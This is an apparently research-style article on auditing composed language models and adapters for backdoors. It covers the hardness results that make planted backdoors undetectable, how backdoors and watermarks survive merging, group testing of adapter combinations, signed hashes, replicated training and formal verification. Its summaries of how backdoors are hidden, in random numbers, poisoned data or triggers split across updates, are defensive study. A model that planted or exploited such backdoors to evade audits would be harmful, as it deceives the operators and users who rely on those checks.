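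An auditor of updates can't assume that the trigger is random, since a source planning a backdoor would normally choose it. It is also unclear whether ordinarily trained networks are more like decision trees or obfuscated circuits.

### Have recent results weakened the assumptions?

Most of these impossibility results assume, without proof, that some problem is hard. All of these assumptions would be false if P = NP, which is still an open question. In the autumn of 2026, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found new attacks on lattice problems, which made it natural to ask whether the assumptions still hold.

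The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of choosing yes-or-no values for n variables to satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. It said that, for some fixed δ above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it by finding algorithms whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n.

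Cryptographers usually assume less. Subexponential hardness, despite its name, also requires a very long running time, of at least 2^(n^c) steps for some fixed c above zero. Polynomial hardness requires only that no algorithm runs in polynomial time, such as n³. Leaving out constants, these are the running times for n = 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million:

| Running time | Number of steps |
|---|---|
| 2ⁿ (exponential) | 2 to the power 33.5 million |
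| 2^(n/√log₂ n) | 2 to the power 6.7 million |
| 2^√n | 2 to the power 5,793 |
| n^(log₂ n) (quasi-polynomial) | 2 to the power 625 |
| n³ (polynomial) | 2 to the power 75 |

An algorithm with the second running time refutes exponential hardness but is far too slow to refute subexponential hardness. A quasi-polynomial algorithm refutes subexponential hardness but not polynomial hardness.

The theorems about backdoors need the following:

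| Result | Hard problem | Hardness needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any model, queries only | Reversing a one-way function | Polynomial |
| Random Fourier features, all weights | Lattice problems | Polynomial |
| Random ReLU networks and noise-added image classifiers, all weights | Planted clique or sparse PCA | Polynomial |
| Strength of statistically undetectable backdoors | Lattice problems | Polynomial, or subexponential if m = 1 |
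| Obfuscated networks and general circuits | Breaking indistinguishability obfuscation | Polynomial, but the 2021 construction assumes subexponential hardness of several problems |

The refutation doesn't invalidate any of them, because none needs exponential hardness. Choudhary and colleagues already acknowledged that subexponential algorithms for sparse PCA exist, so they claim only that a test's advantage shrinks towards zero, not that it becomes negligible in the cryptographic sense.

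A faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't automatically speed up attacks on other problems either, because translating them into 3-SAT may require many more variables. If a problem with an n-bit secret becomes one with n² variables, the new algorithm may take longer than trying all 2ⁿ secrets.

In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) had ChatGPT work out a compact translation for some lattice problems. Learning with errors is the problem of recovering a secret from many equations whose results contain small random errors. Structured versions use equations with a repeating algebraic pattern, which makes cryptography faster but may give attackers more to exploit. The derivation assumes a theorem from the preprints on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and reaches a running time similar to the second row of the table of running times when the secrets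 are binary and the errors very small. It requires such extremely large problems that it gives no size at which the method would overtake existing attacks.

The second development is a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for some structured lattice problems, which Anthropic published on 30 November 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that two widely used structured problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard", although the algorithm is impractical. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers explained that attacking current encryption standards this way takes vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise says that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

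The backdoor theorems rely on unstructured lattices. According to CIRG, Anthropic found no faster quantum attack on mainstream unstructured systems, and no faster attack using ordinary computers on either structured or unstructured systems. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. The theorems are therefore at least as well supported as before.

Two days after Anthropic's announcement, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move to quantum-resistant encryption sooner, which led to rumours that no encryption was safe. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the agency was referring to separate weaknesses. As of 5 December, nobody had publicly shown a practical way to break any encryption in use.

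Any of these assumptions could still fail, with different consequences for an auditor. A fast algorithm for sparse PCA would detect the backdoors that Choudhary and colleagues describe, because telling them from the noise-added reference is exactly the sparse PCA problem. A fast algorithm for lattice problems wouldn't expose the backdoors that Bogdanov and colleagues describe, since their limit on TV doesn't depend on any assumption. But it might let everyone find collisions, which would remove the trainer's advantage.

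Cryptographic constructions can also fail while the assumptions behind them hold. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to search published schemes for flaws and found eight that fail at their stated parameters or claims. In one, a commitment that should bind its maker to a single message could be opened to any message. None of the failures came from solving the underlying hard problem. Backdoored models could have similar flaws, so an auditor may be able to detect a particular backdoor through a mistake in its design, even if the theorem behind it is correct.

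## How many combinations of updates would have to be tested?

Tests of single updates can miss behaviour that needs several of them, so an auditor might test combinations instead. The number of ways to choose k updates from a collection of N is

C(N,k) = N(N − 1)…(N − k + 1)/k!

Aharon and colleagues needed about three minutes on one graphics processor (GPU) to put 50 mathematics questions to a model with eight billion weights. At that speed, testing a collection of 10,000 adapters would take:

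| Adapters combined | Combinations | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 21 days |
| 2 | 49,995,000 | 285 years |
| 3 | about 167 billion | 950,000 years |
| 6 | about 1.4 × 10²¹ | 8 × 10¹⁵ years |

The table assumes that operators always add adapters at full strength. If they choose among three strengths for each adapter, every pair has nine versions and every triple has 27. Testing must also continue as the collection grows, because the next adapter forms 10,000 new pairs, which take another 500 hours.

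Testing every pair is feasible but takes a lot of compute. A thousand GPUs could test all 49,995,000 pairs in 104 days. Only adapters that share a base model can be combined, which reduces the number of pairs to test. The 958 adapters that Liu and colleagues gathered for one base model form 458,403 pairs, which 100 GPUs could test in ten days. Testing all 146 million triples of those adapters would take the same GPUs more than eight years.

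### Group testing

In 1943 Robert Dorfman proposed a way to use fewer tests to find soldiers with syphilis. He suggested mixing blood samples from many soldiers and testing the mixture (*Group Testing*, 2019). A negative result would clear the whole group with one test.

Weight updates need a variant of this method, because two updates may be harmful together even if neither is harmful alone. Austhof, Reyzin and Tani (2025), in *Non-adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs with Queries*, study the general problem, which David Torney introduced in 1999. Each update is a point, and each harmful combination is a hyperedge, a link that joins two or more points. The tester has to find the links by choosing sets of points and learning whether each set contains at least one complete link. Chemists face the same problem when they want to know which substances in a collection react with each other.

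The method works only if a harmful pair still shows its behaviour when unrelated updates are added. If it always does, and an auditor can add any number of adapters at once, a single test of all 10,000 adapters shows whether the collection contains any harmful combination, whatever its size.

If the collection contains a harmful pair, 28 more tests are enough to find one. The auditor numbers the adapters and looks for the smallest n such that adapters 1 to n together show the behaviour. Repeatedly halving the range of possible values finds n in 14 tests, and adapter n must belong to a harmful pair. The auditor then keeps adapter n in every pool and finds its partner the same way. No method can do much better, because 25 yes-or-no answers can distinguish only about 34 million possibilities, fewer than the number of pairs. *Adaptive Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* (2016) gives a procedure that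 matches this kind of limit for more general cases.

An auditor who wants to run all tests at the same time can use random pools. A random pool of 7,000 adapters includes any given pair with probability 0.49. With 34 such pools, the chance that some pair is never together in a pool is below 1%. If exactly one pair is harmful, 42 pools identify it with 99% probability, because any other pair would almost certainly have produced different results.

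More harmful pairs require more tests. If the harmful pairs are scattered at random, Austhof and colleagues' lower bound on the number of tests is roughly h log₂(1/q), where h is the expected number of harmful pairs and q is the probability that a given pair is harmful. For 100 harmful pairs among 10,000 adapters, this is about 1,900 tests. But tampering sources need not scatter their pairs at random. For arbitrary patterns, Austhof and colleagues cite a result that the number of tests needed can grow with the square of the number of harmful pairs if all the tests are chosen in advance.

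### Why pools have to be small

Nobody can usefully test 7,000 adapters at once, because adding that many would damage the model too much. Memory is a lesser obstacle, since an auditor can add the adapters into the base weights one after another. When Aharon and colleagues added four working adapters at full strength, the model's score on a programming test fell from 62.8% to 44.5%. If 7,000 adapters each had a norm of 1.07, the smallest among those four, and were roughly perpendicular, their sum would have a norm of about 90. That is roughly twice the norm of the wrong-base adapter whose effects were already meaningless.

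Averaging the adapters instead of adding them protects the model but weakens each adapter's effect. Liu and colleagues trained an adapter for each of 62 tasks, which raised average accuracy from 46.7% to 65.7%. Including each task's adapter in an average of about 30 public ones improved the result by only 4 percentage points, and including it in an average of all 958 improved it by 0.1 points. Averaging weakens the interaction between two updates even more. If the score is smooth, averaging ten adapters reduces the interaction between any two of them to roughly a hundredth of its size.

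The maximum size of a pool is an open question. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most of the benefit of merging comes from the first five or six models, and *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of models that can be merged successfully is limited. Both results concern useful models, but a pool only has to work well enough to show the behaviour, so ten adapters may be a reasonable guess.

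### The lower bound for small pools

If all pools test negative, an auditor can rule out only the combinations that were together in some pool. Clearing the whole collection therefore requires every set of k updates to appear in at least one pool. A pool of m updates contains C(m,k) such sets, so t pools cover at most t × C(m,k) of them. Hence

t ≥ C(N,k)/C(m,k).

A pool of ten updates contains C(10,2) = 45 pairs, so pooling reduces the number of tests by at most a factor of 45, leaving at least 49,995,000/45 = 1,111,000. At three minutes per test, these would take 100 GPUs 23 days. For triples, the reduction is at most a factor of 120, which still leaves about 1.39 billion tests, or 79 years on the same GPUs.

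Mathematicians call a collection of pools that covers every set of k adapters a covering design. *New constructions for covering designs* (Gordon, Kuperberg and Patashnik, 1995) describes Vojtěch Rödl's result that the lower bound is almost attainable when the pool size stays fixed and the number of adapters is very large. A simple design also comes fairly close to the bound. The auditor divides the 10,000 adapters into 2,000 groups of five and tests every two groups together. This takes 1,999,000 tests, and any two adapters are tested together at least once.

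Choosing pools at random is less efficient. *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) gives a short proof of Paul Erdős and Joel Spencer's general upper bound. The proof starts with random pools, then adds one pool for every combination they missed. Covering all pairs of updates with pools of ten takes about 5.3 million tests this way.

With the same grouping method, the number of tests depends heavily on the pool size limit. If one pool could hold half the collection, the auditor could divide the collection into quarters and test every two quarters together, covering all 49,995,000 pairs in six tests.

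### Does a behaviour survive in a larger merge?

These savings depend on harmful behaviour surviving when other updates are added. In 2024 there was good evidence that it often doesn't. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) proposed merging models to remove backdoors. The researchers trained five versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018, to judge whether film reviews were positive, each with a different kind of backdoor. The triggers worked 95.0% of the time on average. After the researchers averaged the weights of all five models and a clean one, the triggers worked 23.1% of the time. The clean model alone gave the attacker's chosen answer 18.4% of the time by mistake, so the backdoors had almost disappeared.

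The effect depended on which models were merged. One backdoor, triggered by an inserted sentence, worked every time before merging. Averaging the backdoored model with a clean one trained on IMDB film reviews left the success rate at 99.4%, while averaging it with a clean one trained on Amazon product reviews lowered the rate to 23.9%. With both of those and a third clean model, the rate was 5.1%. Part of the decline must come from averaging itself, since each update in an average of six models has a sixth of its original strength.

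Other backdoors survive merging much better. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) merged two backdoored image models with four clean ones. Even with the best merging method tested, triggers worked more than 70% of the time on the affected tasks, and the backdoors also spread to tasks whose own models were clean. In *From Parameters to Feature Space* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), backdoors designed for merging worked 98.4% of the time in a merge of six fully fine-tuned models and 86.1% in a merge of six adapters.

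Zhu, Hu and colleagues also developed a defence that adds another update trained to counteract backdoors. It lowered the two success rates to 0.5% and 3.8%, but also reduced average accuracy by four to five percentage points. Group testing could therefore miss a harmful pair if the pool also contains such an update.

Research on marking models gives similarly mixed results. A watermark makes a model's text statistically recognisable, and a fingerprint is a secret question that only the marked model answers in a certain way. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) found in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* that merging strongly weakens ordinary watermarks, but that watermarks trained with merging in mind last much longer. In *DNF* (2026), fingerprints based on natural-sounding questions largely vanished when the marked model made up about half of the merge, while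 fingerprints based on rare words survived. *CTCC* (2025) reports that the same natural-sounding kind failed even when the marked model made up 80% of the merge. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) shows that developers can design adapters to stop working properly in a merge of eight.

These studies all concern behaviour that a single model or update carries, so they don't measure how well a behaviour split across two updates survives when eight others are added.

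An auditor can compensate for imperfect survival by putting each pair into several different pools. If a behaviour survives in a pool with probability s, independently each time, then r pools all miss it with probability (1 − s)ʳ. These are the numbers of pools per pair that keep this probability below 1%:

| Chance of surviving in a pool of ten | Pools needed per pair | Largest possible saving over testing pairs |
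|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 15 times |
| 50% | 7 | 6.4 times |
| 10% | 44 | almost none |

Assuming independence is optimistic, because a behaviour that nearly any merge of ten adapters destroys would not appear in any of the pools, but would still appear when an operator combines only the two adapters that produce it.

False alarms also reduce the saving. If 1% of harmless pools appear to show the behaviour, 1,111,000 pools produce about 11,000 false alarms. Retesting all 45 pairs in each of these takes about 500,000 more tests.

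### Testing only what people deploy

Most possible combinations never occur. Scharff and colleagues put the number of merged models on Hugging Face at over 40,000, less than a thousandth of the number of possible pairs in a collection of 10,000 adapters. Testing 40,000 merged models at three minutes each would take 2,000 GPU hours. In the records from Alibaba's image generator, only about 1,100 requests used two or more adapters, so they included at most about 1,100 different combinations. Testing these at the same speed would take at most about 55 GPU hours.

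An operator can test each composed model when merging it, before anyone uses it. The number of possible combinations then doesn't matter, because each merge needs only one test, however many updates it includes. The operator also tests the actual scaling factors and doesn't have to assume that the behaviour would survive in a larger pool. But any later change to the factors or the set of updates requires a new test.

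Testing at the moment of merging also shifts the work from the repository to each operator. Exhaustive testing would be an enormous job for the repository, but it would be done once and everyone could use the results. Each operator has little testing to do at merge time, though many may repeat the same test, and hobbyists may skip it. A service that lets customers choose adapters for every request can't make them wait three minutes, so it would have to test popular combinations in advance and refuse or delay the others.

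A repository could take over some of this work by testing the combinations that people use most. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used documented links between parent and child models to trace the relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, including merges. Where such records exist, a repository can look up the merges people have published, but not those they use privately.

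### What a passed test certifies

A test that misses some harmful combinations can lower the risk but can't remove it. If one merge in 1,000 is harmful and the test misses 20% of harmful merges, about one in 5,000 of the merges that pass is harmful. Repeating the test lowers the risk further only if each run could catch behaviour that earlier runs missed, for example because it uses new prompts.

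The test's error rates also limit exhaustive testing. A test that misses 20% of harmful pairs still misses that share when the auditor tests all 49,995,000 pairs. If it also wrongly flags 1% of harmless pairs, it produces about 500,000 false alarms, compared with about 400 from testing 40,000 deployed merges.

The auditor can calculate the chance of missing behaviour that appears on ordinary prompts. If a model misbehaves on a fraction p of these prompts, 50 random ones all miss it with probability (1 − p)⁵⁰. This is 5% when p is about 5.8%, so after 50 faultless answers the auditor can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves on less than 5.8% of such prompts. Lowering this limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts, or three hours per merge instead of three minutes. The calculation gives no useful limit for a backdoor, because ordinary prompts almost never contain its trigger.

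For other tests, an auditor has to estimate the miss rate from known harmful combinations. That estimate may be far too low if the source knows the test and chooses a behaviour that the test often misses.

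## What would verification of a composed model have to include?

A passed test applies only to the exact combination of parts that the auditor tested, and it can miss rare behaviour. An operator who wants more assurance can check what the parts are and how their makers trained them. For some models and inputs, the operator can also prove how the combined model behaves.

### Tying an approval to one combination

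A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number called its hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and the function's design makes it infeasible to find two files with the same one. An auditor can therefore list everything that determines the composed model and sign the list:

```
base model       SHA-256 of every weight file, the configuration and the tokenizer
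adapter 1        SHA-256, factor 0.5
adapter 2        SHA-256, factor 0.5
adapter 3        SHA-256, factor 0.5
merge rule       plain addition in this order, in 32-bit numbers, then rounding to 16 bits
composed model   SHA-256 of the result
```

The digital signature lets anyone confirm that the holder of a secret key approved this list and that nobody has altered it. The list includes the factors because different factors give a different model, and the order and number format because they affect rounding, which can change the sum. A service that adds adapters separately for each request has no composed file to hash, but it can compare the requested adapters and factors with the signed list.

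Hashing a composed model with eight billion weights takes 16 seconds on a computer that hashes one gigabyte per second, since the weights take up 16 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. The method relies on the hash function being sound, the signing key staying secret and the serving software refusing any model that isn't on the approved list. It proves that the operator is running the approved model, but not that the auditor was right to approve it.

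The hashes must also be complete. Aharon and colleagues published only the first 16 digits of each adapter's hash, and for the base model they hashed only the configuration and the first three weight files. That is enough to help other researchers find the same files, but not enough for an approval. Someone could create two adapters whose hashes share the first 16 digits after roughly four billion attempts, and a change to a fourth weight file wouldn't affect the base model's hash.

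### Base version and size

Aharon and colleagues used two simple checks to catch unsuitable adapters. The size check, which requires a norm of at least 1.0, caught an adapter that was nearly empty. The base check, which compares the model name in the adapter's configuration file with the name of the target model, caught one made for Llama 3 instead of Llama 3.1. Two of four candidates for version 0.3 of Mistral-7B-Instruct also failed the base check. Those two had ordinary norms but had been trained on versions 0.1 and 0.2.

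The base check prevented serious damage. With four sound adapters added, the Llama model solved 61.5% of a set of school mathematics problems. Also adding the nearly empty adapter barely changed the score, to 61.2%, while adding the one made for Llama 3 reduced it to 38.1%. A quick test of behaviour would have missed the problem, because on ten short prompts the mismatched adapter changed the model's next-word probabilities less than the sound mathematics adapter did.

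These checks measure quality and prove nothing about safety. The maker of an adapter writes its configuration file, so the base model declared there is only as reliable as the maker. The Llama 3 adapter was publicly listed as compatible with Llama 3.1, but it was easy to catch because its configuration file named the right model. The size check has no upper limit, so it would pass a Gaussian mask with a norm of 40,960. An auditor can easily add one, but a harmful adapter can have an ordinary norm.

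### Repeating the training

An auditor can check an update's origin by repeating the training that supposedly produced it. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, describe a method called proof-of-training-steps, which does this one step at a time:

1. The trainer and the auditor start from the same weights.
2. The trainer performs one training step on a batch of examples, then reports the new weights, the batch, the settings and the random seed.
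3. The auditor repeats the step but updates only the last layers, which saves time.
4. The auditor measures the distance between the two versions of those layers and rejects the step if it exceeds a threshold. Repeated honest runs, which differ slightly, determine the threshold.

Seddik and colleagues tested four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The trainer claimed to have used clean data but had poisoned part of the batch by adding examples that teach a backdoor. For three of the models, comparing only the output layer showed a marked difference when 10% of the batch was poisoned. For Llama 3.2 1B, the difference was marked only when 50% was poisoned, although 10% was enough to make the trigger work 56% of the time on average. Comparing a few more layers made the check more sensitive. The auditor's step was up to three times faster than the trainer's.

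The method needs identical hardware on both sides, because different processors round differently. It also suits adapters poorly, since LoRA normally leaves the output layer unchanged. An auditor would have to repeat the adapter's own training.

If the auditor compares every weight that the updates change, the result carries over to the sum. Suppose each update Δᵢ is within a distance εᵢ of the auditor's own version. The composed model is then within

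|λ₁|ε₁ + |λ₂|ε₂ + … + |λₖ|εₖ

of the model that the auditor's versions would give, because distances can at most add up. For three updates at half strength, each within 0.01, the limit is 0.015. Tests of behaviour offer nothing comparable, since harmless behaviours can combine into a harmful one. The comparison should cover the finished updates. If the auditor accepts a thousand steps one by one, each starting from the trainer's latest weights, small deviations can build up to a thousand times the tolerance or more.

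An auditor who has to repeat an adapter's whole training can use the new copy and discard the original, which makes the tolerance and the matching hardware unnecessary. Retraining takes about as much compute as the original training, and the source has to share its data.

Even a perfect match shows only that the training followed the declared recipe. If the declared data teach the unwanted behaviour, the auditor will reproduce it. Someone therefore also has to examine the data, and should do so for all the updates together, because examples that look harmless in each set may teach parts of one behaviour.

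### Comparing several trainers

An auditor who lacks the computing power to repeat the training can pay others to do it. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) divide a training run into short stretches. One cloud provider trains the model, and the client downloads the weights after each stretch. At random points, the client also sends the same starting weights and instructions to other providers and measures how far apart the returned models are. Honest providers should return similar models that differ only because of randomness in training. If the main provider's model lies outside this cluster, the client treats the provider as malicious.

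In an experiment where half the providers each inserted their own backdoor, the method identified 99.6% of the malicious ones. It also worked with as few as three providers. It tolerates small differences between honest runs and doesn't require the client to know what a backdoor looks like. However, some providers must be honest, and the malicious ones must not collude or use identical backdoors. These conditions are easier to meet with cloud providers that the auditor chooses than with the unknown makers of public adapters.

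The client can save money by accepting less certainty. If three providers train a random tenth of the stretches and one provider trains the rest, training costs 1.2 times as much as usual. A provider that tampers with one stretch then has a 10% chance of having it compared with the other providers' results, and one that tampers with ten has a 65% chance of having at least one compared.

### Controlling the random numbers

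The random numbers used in training also need checking. Goldwasser and colleagues planted a backdoor in random Fourier models by changing only the random numbers, while running the honest algorithm on the honest data. Replaying the training with the same numbers would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. The researchers suggest having the auditor supply the numbers, having the trainer prove they were sampled correctly, or having several servers generate them together.

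Joint generation works if at least one server is honest. Each server commits to a number, and once all have committed, they reveal their numbers and add them modulo 256. For example, 57, 200 and 131 add up to 388, which gives 388 − 256 = 132. The total is uniformly random if at least one number is uniformly random and chosen independently of the others, which is the same property that hides a secret in an additive share. Without the commitments, the last server could wait to see the others' numbers and then choose its own to produce any total it wanted.

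If the auditor draws the random numbers separately for each adapter, the sources cannot put matching masks into the weights, and the adapters can depend on one another only through the data and settings. If the sources also chose the data and settings independently, the earlier bound for uncoordinated sources would apply. With the same success and error rates as in that example, at least one of three adapters would differ from honest ones by a total variation distance of about 0.31. Controlling the randomness can therefore make single-update audits more informative, but only if the auditor knows what to test for.

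The remaining route for a backdoor is the training data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors*, the hidden part was in the random numbers. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that labels can't hide a trigger in the same way. Suppose an attacker installs a rule for recognising triggers using only the labels of training examples, such as whether the model should give the malicious response. The training procedure has then learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many examples of the same kind can run the same procedure and learn it too. A rule that no feasible algorithm can learn from examples can't be installed this way.

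Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the rule was based on a hard lattice-type problem. The argument also extends to several updates, because training three adapters and adding them is still a procedure that turns labelled examples into a model.

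The theorem doesn't cover how a defender gets examples of the trigger. An auditor who repeats the training has the source's own examples, but nobody has marked which are poisoned. The theorem also doesn't cover attacks that tailor the training inputs to the secret rule, so controlling the weights and the randomness doesn't remove every way to hide such a rule.

### Certificates for private models

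Cryptographic model certification lets a source that won't share its data or weights prove properties of its model. The source commits to the model and uses a zero-knowledge proof to show, for example, that the committed model answers 95% of an audit set correctly. A similar proof can show that the source trained the model as declared. Goldwasser and colleagues note that proving correct training takes considerably more work than the training itself, and Jia and colleagues consider current techniques too computationally demanding for this purpose.

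A valid proof can also establish less than the auditor wants. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) produced models that passed the audit with over 99% accuracy but scored below 30% on new data from the same distribution. The cryptography worked correctly, but the source knew the audit questions before committing to a model. Six of the nine published schemes that Luck and colleagues examined were at least partly vulnerable, for instance because they allowed public test sets.

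Their remedy is to fix the order of events. The source commits to the model, the auditor then draws new test examples, and the source proves how the committed model performs on them. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t, tests n examples and accepts if the measured rate is at most t + δ. The probability of rejecting a model that meets the target, and the probability of accepting one whose true rate exceeds t + 2δ, are each at most

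2e^(−2nδ²).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.02, this is about 0.0007. Halving δ requires four times as many examples for the same certainty. The result applies only to the distribution the auditor samples from, so a backdoor whose trigger almost never occurs there will pass.

For composed models, every source should commit to its update before seeing the others' files, so that the last source can't adjust its update to suit the rest. The operator should also fix the scaling factors before the auditor draws any prompts. If the weights are public, publishing a hash is enough, without a zero-knowledge proof. Committing in advance doesn't repair proofs of correct training, because the source still chooses the training data. Luck and colleagues suggest that people could sign their own records so that a source couldn't copy or invent them, but leave an efficient version to future work.

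### Proving how a network behaves

Formal verification proves that a model has a property for every input in a specified region, rather than testing a sample of inputs. A typical property is that an image classifier gives the same answer for every version of a photograph in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a set amount. The verifier either proves the property or finds a counterexample. It works on the finished weights, so it doesn't matter how many updates produced them.

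Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, use a small example to show why quick methods can fail. A network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, and the next adds the two results, so the output is always 2x₁ and lies between −2 and 2. A method that tracks only the range of each number gives a range of −2 to 2 for both the sum and the difference, and therefore −4 to 4 for the output. This bound is too loose to prove that the output never exceeds 3.

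A complete verifier then splits the region. Halving the range of both inputs gives four smaller regions, and the same method proves the limit of 3 in each. With 20 inputs, halving every range gives about a million regions. Cleverer methods need far fewer splits, but the general problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed 26.8 gigabytes of GPU memory to compute bounds for a network with about a billion weights in a single wide layer. Dividing the work between two GPUs halved the memory each one needed.

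*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on current tools, which had up to six hours for each set of problems. The networks included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, and small vision transformers. Progress on language models is much more limited. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports guaranteed output ranges for transformers with 1,200 to 265,000 weights, which took about 54 seconds per input to compute for the largest. An eight-billion-weight model is about 30,000 times larger than that transformer. The guaranteed ranges cover small numerical changes around one input, so they wouldn't rule out a trigger phrase elsewhere in a text.

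Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, but the actual network rounds its calculations. A proof result close to the limit may therefore change with the software or processor.

A verifier that can only query the model cannot feasibly prove a claim about every possible text. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that in the worst case, this would take about as many queries as there are texts of the permitted length. Verification becomes practical when the operator restricts the inputs. A form with three menus of 20, 50 and 12 options allows only 12,000 inputs. Testing all of them takes 12 hours at about 3.6 seconds per answer, the speed Aharon and colleagues reached with an eight-billion-weight model. If the claim holds in every test, it is proved for that form, provided the software rejects every other input and the model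 always gives the same answer to the same input.

### Guarantees that depend on the other updates

Assume-guarantee reasoning divides a proof among components. Each component has a guarantee and a list of assumptions about the others, and whoever combines them has to check that every assumption holds. This avoids requiring an update to be safe in combination with every possible other update, which is impossible.

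Consider a model with two weights whose behaviour score is their product, w₁w₂. A score of 1 or more counts as unwanted. The first update changes only w₁, and two candidates for the second update change only w₂:

| Updates added | w₁ | w₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| First | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Candidate A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Candidate B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| First and A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
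| First and B | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.35 |

Each of the three updates passes a test on its own. The auditor of the first update could guarantee that the score stays below 1 if the other update leaves w₁ unchanged and keeps w₂ between 0 and 1, because the score is then at most 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. An operator can see from the files, without running the combination, that candidate A meets this assumption and candidate B doesn't.

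The assumption must be something the operator can check independently. Suppose one certificate guarantees that the first update is safe if the second is, and another guarantees that the second is safe if the first is. Both guarantees hold when both updates are unsafe, so together they don't show that either update is safe. The limit on w₂ avoids this circularity because it depends on only one file.

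An assumption can also be stricter than necessary. Here the score stays below 1 for any w₂ below about 1.11, so limiting w₂ to 1 rejects some harmless updates. In *Trust a Few*, Mittal and Thakkar (2026) compute the weakest sufficient assumptions for security protocols. They list the assumptions that would stop each possible attack, then look for the smallest sets that include at least one from every list. In one example, Bob sends Alice a challenge and she signs it to show that he is talking to her. This requires Alice's signing key to be secret and the challenge to be new, but Bob's key doesn't have to be secret.

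Mittal and Thakkar also show when combining protocols requires more assumptions. Attackers may be able to pass off a message from one protocol as a message from the other, even under the assumptions that protected each protocol separately. Interactions between weight updates pose a similar problem. However, their method starts from a finite list of possible assumptions and a tool that finds attacks, and neither exists for large language models.

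A useful guarantee for a real adapter would have to cover every companion within some limit. Suppose the companion may change each entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by up to 0.00024, which is the change per weight when an update of norm 1 is spread evenly over the matrix. If the inputs to this matrix lie between −1 and 1, each output can move by up to about 1, and later layers may enlarge the uncertainty. Without a practical bound on interactions, auditors of a large model often have to make the strictest assumption, that the companions are particular files with particular hashes. The guarantee then covers only one composed model.

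### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An operator can also try to make a backdoor useless without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a method that runs the model on several copies of the input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers. If the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, the averaged answer is nearly the same with and without that change. The method takes only a few runs per input and needs no access to the weights.

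The operator has to know how large the trigger can be, because too little noise leaves the backdoor working and too much spoils the answers to ordinary inputs. An attacker who knows the noise level can prepare for it. Adding noise also makes little sense for a trigger phrase, since inserting a phrase isn't a small numerical change.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents methods that don't depend on the trigger's size. The idea comes from self-correcting programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 256 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 37 + 50, the user picks a random number, say 120, and asks the program for 37 + 120 = 157 and 50 − 120 = 186. The user then asks for 157 + 186, which is 343, or 87 modulo 256. The program never receives the original question. All three answers are right about 61% of the time,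 so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct answer.

Their method for models works if the correct answer is close to a linear function of the input. For any input, even one an attacker chose, the operator draws two random points on a straight line with it, chosen so that each point on its own is a typical input. A model that is accurate on most inputs will probably answer both correctly, and extending the line through the two answers gives the answer for the original input. The operator repeats this several times and takes the median.

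This method needs no assumption about how the backdoor works, but it requires the model to be accurate on most inputs, which the operator can test by sampling. The method also magnifies small errors. With 1,000 input numbers and a desired accuracy of 0.1, the basic version needs a model accurate to 0.000005 on most inputs. Other versions cover polynomials and some simple yes-or-no functions, such as shallow decision trees.

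These methods work just as well when a behaviour comes from several updates, because they use only the composed model's answers. But their guarantees depend on the task having a simple mathematical form, and nobody has shown that writing text or code has one.

### Approving three adapters

Suppose an operator wants to combine a French, a mathematics and a medical adapter, each at half strength, with a base model that has eight billion weights. The makers of the French and mathematics adapters share their training data. The maker of the medical adapter can't, because the data come from patients. Users can type freely, and the service also has a booking form with 12,000 possible inputs.

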